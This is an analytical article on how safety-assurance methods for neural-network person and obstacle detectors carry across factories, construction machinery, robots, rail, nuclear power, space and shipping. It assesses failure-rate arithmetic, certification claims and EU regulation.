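Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich tried to transfer a development process instead of a product. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) applies the process in the car specification ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that stops a robot arm when a person approaches.

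The cycle of setting requirements, collecting data, testing and correcting weaknesses carried over well, but its content had to change. The researchers took their risk assessment from machinery standards. They organised the operational design domain like a British specification for automated driving but filled it with factory conditions, such as a maximum walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

The network then had to meet performance level b, a grade from the machinery standard ISO 13849 that allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. On a deliberately difficult test set, it missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine successive frames would meet this requirement, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 in a million, which is below 10⁻⁵. They add that this works only if the frames are statistically independent.

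The frames are clearly not independent. Two of the difficult cases were a person bending down to tie a shoe and a person hidden behind a box, and either could last much longer than nine frames. The calculation also compares a probability per encounter with a limit per hour. If people approach the robot ten times an hour, 4 failures in a million encounters becomes about four in 100,000 hours, which exceeds the limit. At that rate, the system would need eleven frames even if they were independent.

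The system uses three cameras and adds a conventional motion detector, which should help with unusual poses. But both the network and the motion detector could miss a person who has collapsed and lies still. The system is still at the research stage, and Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* presents it as an assistance system used in addition to light barriers.

The process they borrowed is also new to certifiers in its own industry. TÜV Rheinland (2026) completed its first ISO/PAS 8800 certification in August. The certificate covers the management processes of a development centre at the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng, so it does not show that any particular network is safe.

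### A pass mark for construction machines

*Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), from the German assessors at DGUV Test, lists the tests that cameras must pass if they are used to alert the drivers of diggers and similar machines to people nearby. It has been in force since 1 February, and its sources include a car standard for the dummy pedestrians used in testing.

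A test person stands or kneels in at least 20 places, once with a high-visibility vest and helmet and once without. In further tests, about a third of the person's body is hidden. The camera must detect the person within 0.3 seconds and give a warning every time. It must also never mistake a cylinder for a person, even one covered in high-visibility material.

Assessors can run these tests without examining the network's training or weights, which makes the method easy to transfer. However, the main test requires only about 40 trials. Even if all 40 succeed, assessors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the camera misses fewer than about 7% of people in such conditions. The machine also stands still during the tests, and there is no heavy rain, dust or fog.

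That may be enough for a warning aid, because the driver still has to look. The document sets no integrity level, so passing would not justify using the camera to stop the machine in place of a certified safety sensor.

### Halos moves from cars to robots

On 22 June 2026 NVIDIA announced a robot version of Halos, a safety system it originally developed for cars. The company carried over its development procedures, its tools and Halos Core, an operating system certified to car standards. The robot version runs on a different computer, IGX Thor, and has to meet IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 instead of ISO 26262.

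NVIDIA's technical description says that assessments by two TÜV organisations "confirm compliance across both domains". But according to the company's press release (NVIDIA, 2026), TÜV SÜD had inspected the Thor chip and Halos Core for the car standard, while TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robot platform for "functional safety certification readiness". Halos Core for robots was available only in early access.

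The computer includes a separate "safety island" with its own power and clock. NVIDIA describes the island as SIL 3 capable, meaning that engineers can use it in a SIL 3 function. That capability does not extend to a neural network running elsewhere on the computer, so a robot maker still has to show that its own network detects people reliably enough.

NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection lab that checks whether customers have integrated Halos correctly. The customer then takes NVIDIA's report to an independent certifier. This could save the certifier from starting from the beginning, but it means NVIDIA is inspecting products built on its own platform. NVIDIA also holds leading roles in the committees for IEC 61508 and TS 22440.

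### A forklift that switches off its own protection

One Halos application uses cameras mounted in the building. Automatic forklifts often slow down or stop inside a lorry trailer because their own sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. NVIDIA describes how the external cameras can prevent this:

1. A neural network tracks people and the forklift across several cameras.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and out-of-distribution images, such as those from a hall where a light has failed.
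3. Another program combines the cameras' reports and discards any that are too old.
4. A simple decision program on the safety island mutes the forklift's own safety system if the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area.
5. If a person enters or the monitor raises an alarm, the decision program turns the forklift's safety system back on.

The network's output can suspend conventional protection, which reverses the usual safety channel, so the network itself performs a safety-critical function. If workers enter the loading area ten times a day during loading and the cameras miss one entry in 1,000, the forklift will operate near an undetected person about once every 100 days.

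False alarms are less of a problem for this monitor than for one in a car, because they only make the forklift slow down again. Like other monitors, though, it can miss errors on ordinary images. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, but that inspection assessed only the design, so a warehouse would still need evidence about its own cameras and layout.

### Agility's humanoid robot

Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit, was the first company to adopt Halos for robots. Its *Built for the Real World* explains why ordinary machine safety was difficult to apply. An early version had an external safety controller, but the robot fell over if it lost contact with it. Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot and programmed it to make a controlled stop before cutting the power. The company still considered this insufficient, so its deployed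 Digits work behind barriers.

Agility's Digit 5 robot, unveiled in September 2026, uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours. Those hours are useful evidence about hardware and balance, but they provide little evidence of how well Digit 5 will detect people, because barriers kept people away from the earlier models.

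Agility has since added protection outside the robot through a partnership with FORT Robotics, which includes a portable stop button and sensing beyond the robot's own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, and *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) still described it as under development in November. Agility plans to obtain final certification after the NVIDIA inspection. ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that must keep moving to stay upright, is also unfinished.

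### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law will require outside approval for some of these products from 20 January 2027, when the EU Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, as well as machines with such systems built in.

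The wording fits a network that keeps learning in service, but it may not cover a frozen model. A manufacturer of a frozen person detector could argue that the category does not apply, although the detector raises most of the same evidence problems as a network that keeps learning.

For self-evolving systems, the Regulation requires limits that keep the machine within its defined task and space. The machine must also record safety-related decisions and keep the records for a year. These rules resemble a safety channel combined with monitoring in service. They do not specify how accurate a network must be, so assessors will have to judge that themselves unless standards such as TS 22440 specify it.

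### Rail and nuclear power

Driverless metros have run for decades without neural networks because fences and platform doors keep people off the track. Ordinary railways are more open. Their signalling systems can already enforce speed limits and keep trains apart, but they cannot detect a person or a fallen tree on the line.

The German project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens and funded by the government, ran from 2022 to 2024. It tried to adapt the kinds of perception networks and structured safety arguments used for self-driving cars to railway safety standards for a driverless regional train. Among other changes, the detection distance had to increase, because a train at 120 km/h that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 800 metres to stop, compared with 33 metres for a car braking hard from 72 km/h. The project developed methods and a proposed safety case, but it did not put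 a driverless train into service.

Nuclear regulators have moved more slowly. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published a joint paper on AI in nuclear applications. They advise companies to consider how much harm a failure could cause and how independently the AI acts, and to design the plant so that an AI failure has limited consequences. Their advice is close to the safety-channel approach, but the paper does not approve any system. In October the American regulator published a review of gaps in its own rules.

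Nuclear plants have begun using AI for less dangerous work. In 2024, for example, the Diablo Canyon plant in California introduced a system that helps staff search technical documents. This is not evidence that a neural network could protect a reactor.

### Space and shipping

Researchers at Stanford University tested a network on Astrobee, a small flying robot inside the International Space Station. Somrita Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that the network suggests a path, and a conventional program then refines it and enforces the safety limits. When the suggested path was good, the conventional program needed about half as many rounds of calculation in tests with familiar obstacles. A bad suggestion mainly slows the calculation, because the conventional program always determines the final path. The test was a demonstration on a robot that moves slowly in a small space.

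At sea, the crew is usually the fallback if an automated navigation system fails. In 2022 the gas tanker Prism Courage crossed the Pacific with a navigation system from Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai. The system steered for about half of the 20,000-kilometre voyage while the crew remained on board, and the American Bureau of Shipping monitored the trial. Avikus said the system avoided other ships about 100 times. Even if it made no mistakes, that would show only that it fails in fewer than about 3% of such encounters, which is not enough to justify removing the crew.

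| Sector | Approach | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | IEC 61508 extended to AI | Advice published in 2024, requirements in draft | Bureau of Indian Standards, ISO/IEC |
| Factory machines | Neural network as safety sensor | Certified to SIL 1 | Invanta |
| Factory machines | Development process from cars | Research | Kurzidem and colleagues |
| Construction machines | Fixed tests for a warning camera | Test rules in force since February 2026 | DGUV Test |
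| Robots | Independent ultrasonic sensor | Certified to SIL 2 | exida |
| Humanoid robots | Halos platform from cars | In development, certification still to come | NVIDIA |
| Forklifts | External cameras with a runtime monitor | Safety concept inspected | NVIDIA |
| Rail | Safety case for obstacle detection | Research, ended in 2024 | safe.trAIn |
| Nuclear power | Limiting the effects of AI failure | Regulators' advice | Joint paper of 2024 |
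| Space | Conventional program completes the network's plan | Demonstrated on the space station | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Shipping | Crew as fallback | Trial voyage in 2022 | Avikus |

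## What decides whether an approach will work in a new sector?

Few of these transfers have gone far enough to judge by their results. An older trial shows why some parts of a system move to a new sector more easily than others. In 2018 Siemens equipped a tram in Potsdam with sensors and an object detector made for cars. *The Autonomous Siemens Tram* (Palmer, Sema and colleagues, 2021) reports that the camera detector found nearly every car and pedestrian but also raised many false alarms. The car radar did badly because power poles and metal sleepers reflected so strongly that pedestrians could not be distinguished from them.

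Trams also brake much more gently than cars. Emergency braking is likely to injure unsecured passengers, so the automated system used only the ordinary brake. That brake needs about 80 metres to stop the tram from 50 km/h, while a car braking hard needs about 16 metres. The tram takes nearly 12 seconds to stop, but software can reliably predict the movements of people and cars only a few seconds ahead. A safety driver was on board throughout.

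Whether an approach will work in a new sector usually depends on five conditions: whether a safe state exists and how fast the system can reach it, whether engineers can specify the right answer, whether a simpler independent check is available, how much operating data accumulates before somebody is likely to get hurt, and how low the failure rate has to be.

### How each condition works

Safety channels and runtime monitors respond to a problem after detecting it, so they need a safe state that the system can reach. Some systems, such as aircraft, cannot safely stop, and *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) adds pacemakers as another example. The longer a system takes to reach its safe state, the earlier the warning must come. Stopping can also move the risk elsewhere. A union safety official told Hunter,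 McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, that closing a railway line leads people to drive instead, which is more dangerous.

Testers and verifiers compare a network's answers with a specification, which can differ between countries and even change during a flight. National railway authorities may set different minimum sizes for the obstacles a system must detect, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, notes that a landing aid must above all avoid mistaking a motorway for the runway, but that missing an object on the runway becomes the worse error close to the ground.

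Sometimes the simpler check is a cautious default. The Siemens tram planned to stop at every signal unless its network identified permission to go, so a missed signal only caused a delay. The same rule would not work for obstacles, because the track is nearly always clear and a tram that treated it as blocked by default would never move.

Operating data is most useful if something else protects people while the company collects it. On railways, serious accidents are also too rare to measure safety by. The route designers Hunter and colleagues interviewed rely on guidelines that come from earlier lines and are updated after incidents, but a new kind of train control has no such history.

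The required failure rate depends on how much risk society tolerates. The National Academies committee notes that the tolerable risk for an aircraft differs between commercial and military use. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, 2023) gives European railway limits of 10⁻⁷ for an accident that kills one person and 10⁻⁹ for one that kills more. If a network moves from a task with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour to one with a limit of 10⁻⁹, its maker needs 10,000 times as many failure-free hours.

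A company can make some of these conditions easier to meet by limiting what the system can do, for example by lowering a vehicle's top speed. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) predicts that many applications will have no adequate safety argument unless the company restricts where the system operates or how often it is available.

### One person detector in three places

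Suppose a company has a network that detects people up to 80 metres away and makes one false detection an hour. It sells the network to makers of warehouse robots, trains and aircraft. On the aircraft, the network is used to detect repair crews on the runway, and hitting a crew's truck could destroy the aircraft.

The figures for the train's speed and braking come from Tagiew. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) gives the train's failure limit and the rate at which it meets obstacles. The other figures are assumptions.

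| | Warehouse robot | Train | Landing aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 m/s | 36 m/s (130 km/h) | 70 m/s |
| Response | Stops within a second | Brakes and sounds its horn | Abandons the landing and climbs |
| Distance needed | 3 m | 652 m | 560 m |
| Effect of one false alarm an hour | A few lost seconds | An emergency stop every hour | One abandoned landing in 30 |
| Meets people | 10 times an hour | Twice a day | Once in 100,000 landings |
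| Dangerous failures allowed | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in a billion hours |
| Misses allowed | 1 in a million encounters | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The robot travels 1.2 metres in the second it takes to react and brake, and a person walking towards it covers another 1.6 metres, so it needs 2.8 metres in total. The network's range is ample for this in an open aisle. But if somebody steps out from behind a shelf two metres ahead, the robot can't stop in time however good the network is, so it has to slow down at corners. At half the speed it needs only 1.4 metres. A certified laser scanner can cover these distances, and the company can run the network alongside it and count the network's misses without endangering anyone.

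The train would slow only from 130 to 122 km/h before it reached a person 80 metres ahead. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at 45 km/h or less. An independent lidar check would help only partly. *LiDAR-Guided Monocular 3D Object Detection for Long-Range Railway Monitoring* (2025) puts lidar's range at 250 to 500 metres, which is enough to stop a train travelling at 80 to 114 km/h.

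Human drivers cannot stop in time either. Tagiew cites measurements in which drivers detected a person at a median of 240 metres by day and less than 60 metres at night. European rules let a manufacturer compare its system with a human driver instead of calculating the risk directly, so the safety argument can be about warning people and reducing harm. A horn sounded at 240 metres gives someone on the track about seven seconds to get away, compared with about two seconds at 80 metres.

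False alarms are also much more disruptive on a train. Many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped, and the trains behind them have to wait. Tagiew concludes that false alarms must be much rarer than misses.

The aircraft flies 80 metres in little more than a second. If it takes eight seconds to start climbing, it needs to detect the crew from at least 560 metres away. Climbing also only postpones the problem, because the aircraft still has to land somewhere, and with less fuel.

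The aircraft can be allowed to miss a much larger share of the people it encounters because people are so rarely on the runway, but that rarity also makes evidence from service slow to collect. By the 3/n rule, the robot's maker needs 3 million encounters without a miss, which 100 robots working 16 hours a day would have in about six months. A thousand trains running all day would need more than three years. The aircraft needs only 15,000 encounters, but these would take 1.5 billion landings, or decades of flights by all the world's airlines. The manufacturer could instead stage the encounters on a closed runway, provided it could also show how often crews are on the runway in normal operation.

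Gleirscher and colleagues propose an obstacle detection system for freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They estimate that current camera detectors miss at least 2% of obstacles, and assume 4% in their example. Their system pairs a neural network with a conventional image program, and the train brakes if either one detects an obstacle. This cuts misses to 0.16% if the two fail independently. Three such pairs would then fail together about 3.4 times in ten billion hours, well within the limit of one failure in ten million hours.

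If the other two pairs also missed just 1% of the obstacles that one pair misses, the combined miss rate would be about 13 times the limit. Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing for independence by checking whether the two programs in a pair rely on the same pixels. But two programs can rely on different pixels of a dim figure and both miss it. The train brakes if any of the six detectors reports an obstacle, so if each raises one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the train makes an unnecessary emergency stop about once a week.

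A failing drone cannot postpone its landing, but it may be able to choose another place to land. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a network that ranks possible landing places in a city and a monitor that re-examines each one at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects one, the drone tries the next, and if it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is. A false alarm therefore usually does little more than send the drone to its second choice. In tests on only 70 images and altered copies of them, this procedure was much safer than opening the parachute immediately.

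### How far each approach is likely to spread

The estimates in the last column are inferences from the five conditions and from the transfers companies have tried so far. None of them appears in a source.

| Approach | Safe state | Specified answer | Simpler check | Operating data | Strict failure limit | Likely spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety channels | Essential | For the channel only | Essential | Little needed | Can meet it if the channel catches the error | Wide where stopping is safe |
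| Runtime monitors | Needed for a response | Not needed for most | Not needed | Some, to set thresholds | Cannot meet it alone | Wide, as an extra |
| Redundancy | Helpful | Not needed to compare answers | Helpful as one of the paths | A great deal, to show independence | Limited by shared mistakes | Wide, with modest credit |
| Formal verification | Not needed | Essential | Not needed | Not needed | Can meet it for the proved property | Narrow |
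| Exhaustive checking | Not needed | Essential | Not needed | Not needed | Can meet it for the listed inputs | Narrow |
| Statistical evidence | Not needed | Needed for each test case | Protects people during collection | Essential | Impractical at the strictest levels | Wide at low integrity levels |
| Controlled updates | Helpful during a trial release | Needed as a pass mark | Helpful | Needed to detect drift | Preserves earlier evidence | Wide, but slow in aviation |

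Safety channels will probably spread furthest in factories and warehouses, where machines can stop quickly and makers can already buy certified sensors. They are less likely to work for fast trains until a simple sensor can detect obstacles more than half a kilometre ahead. They suit aircraft tasks that a conventional controller can take over.

Monitors are easy to add to almost any network, so most sectors will probably use them. But assessors have little reason to accept a monitor as the main protection unless it checks a measurable operating condition, such as rain or position. Redundancy will also spread, because many vehicles already carry several sensors. Assessors will probably accept that a second channel makes failures ten or a hundred times rarer, but not that the combined failure rate is the product of the two channels' rates.

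Formal verification and exhaustive checking should transfer to any sector where a neural network can be used to reproduce a trusted table or calculation. Most industries have such tasks, but they are a small share of what companies want neural networks to do. In the next few years, neither approach is likely to show that a camera network interprets a whole scene correctly.

Statistical evidence is a practical way to show failure rates down to roughly one dangerous failure per million hours, but only very large fleets can use it to show lower rates. Controlled updates are the easiest approach to copy because they are mainly a procedure. Carmakers and machine builders could adopt update plans like those for medical devices fairly soon, but each would need a pass mark suited to its product.

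### General methods or sector rules?

Supporters of general methods want to avoid solving the same problem separately in every industry. SAFEXPLAIN, a project listed in the EU's research database CORDIS, is developing shared safety designs for deep learning, with cars, trains and spacecraft as test cases. Gleirscher and colleagues apply UL 4600, written for driverless vehicles, to freight trains because, under the railway standards, redundancy counts as protection only against random hardware faults.

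Hunter and colleagues interviewed eight British railway professionals, who were more doubtful. They said a train driver must know the signals and crossings kilometres ahead, and may spend weeks or months learning a new route. Most welcomed technology that assists drivers, but not technology that replaces them. The interviewees were recruited through a train drivers' union, which has an interest in keeping drivers, but the Siemens trial supports their point that car technology can't be used on trains without changes. An engineer can use general methods to work out what to ask about range, braking and fallback, but needs knowledge of the sector to answer those questions.

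EU lawmakers have faced the same choice. *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amends the AI Act so that machinery no longer falls directly under the Act's high-risk requirements. The European Commission must instead write corresponding rules into the Machinery Regulation. The stated reason, as quoted by the French workplace-safety organisation EUROGIP, is to simplify the rules and suit "the specific nature of machinery".

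DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby group, estimates in *AI omnibus* (2026) that avoiding two separate assessments saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. VDMA, which represents German machine builders, also wanted sector rules, but during the negotiations it said it would rather keep the original law than accept a complicated compromise. Medical devices still come under both sets of rules.

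In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions that the replacement rules may not arrive until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker and keeps no record of why. Industry standards can guide manufacturers in the meantime, but they cannot create a legal duty. The unions mainly worry about this gap and what the new rules will leave out. Sector rules could protect workers just as well if they covered training data, testing and records.

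### Could fleet data replace classical checks?

Supporters of large end-to-end driving models expect fleet data to make classical checks unnecessary. Hand-written rules can also be wrong, and a large fleet encounters situations that no engineer would think to list. Collecting enough data is also more feasible than it first appears. Ten million cars driving an hour a day would accumulate three billion hours in 300 days, enough to show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour if nothing went wrong. Showing that they match a human rate of one fatal accident per million hours would take less than a day.

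But the cars drive those three billion hours after they are deployed. If the model caused one fatal accident every ten million hours, there would be 300 such accidents in those 300 days. A new version of the model would need new evidence, and a supervising driver may correct errors before they cause crashes. Smaller fleets also accumulate evidence much more slowly. 30,000 airliners flying ten hours a day would need 27 years to reach three billion hours.

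*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says a single end-to-end network is unlikely to be acceptable in aviation for functions with moderate or higher safety requirements. Relying on fleet data is therefore easiest to justify for cars that only have to be safer than human drivers, and even in those cars a safety channel can protect people while the data accumulates.

### Cost and the shortage of assessors

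Forsberg and colleagues, some of whom worked for the aircraft maker Saab, concluded in 2020 that only "the most valuable implementations" justify the effort. Their design for a landing aid shows why, with three kinds of camera, a main network, a second network that estimates uncertainty, several monitors and a redundant system. Safety engineers normally try to avoid such complexity.

This view is still reasonable for camera networks at high integrity levels, but it is too pessimistic about small networks that replace a known calculation, which need much less protection. The number of products sold also matters. An approval cost of €600,000 adds €6,000 to the cost of each machine if 100 are sold, but only €60 if 10,000 are sold.

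Even a company that can pay may have to wait for an assessor. Team-NB, the association of European medical-device assessors, warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could "massively hinder" the AI Act, as Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup*. Team-NB later calculated that less than two years would remain to appoint assessors and then assess the devices, and it expected bottlenecks. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025), the rules for AI in regulated products now apply from August 2028, but only one of the supporting standards had appeared by October 2026.

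Approaches that assessors already understand have an advantage. A machinery assessor can review a laser scanner and a stopping circuit with existing skills, but few assessors yet have the expertise to judge whether a million training images represent a warehouse.
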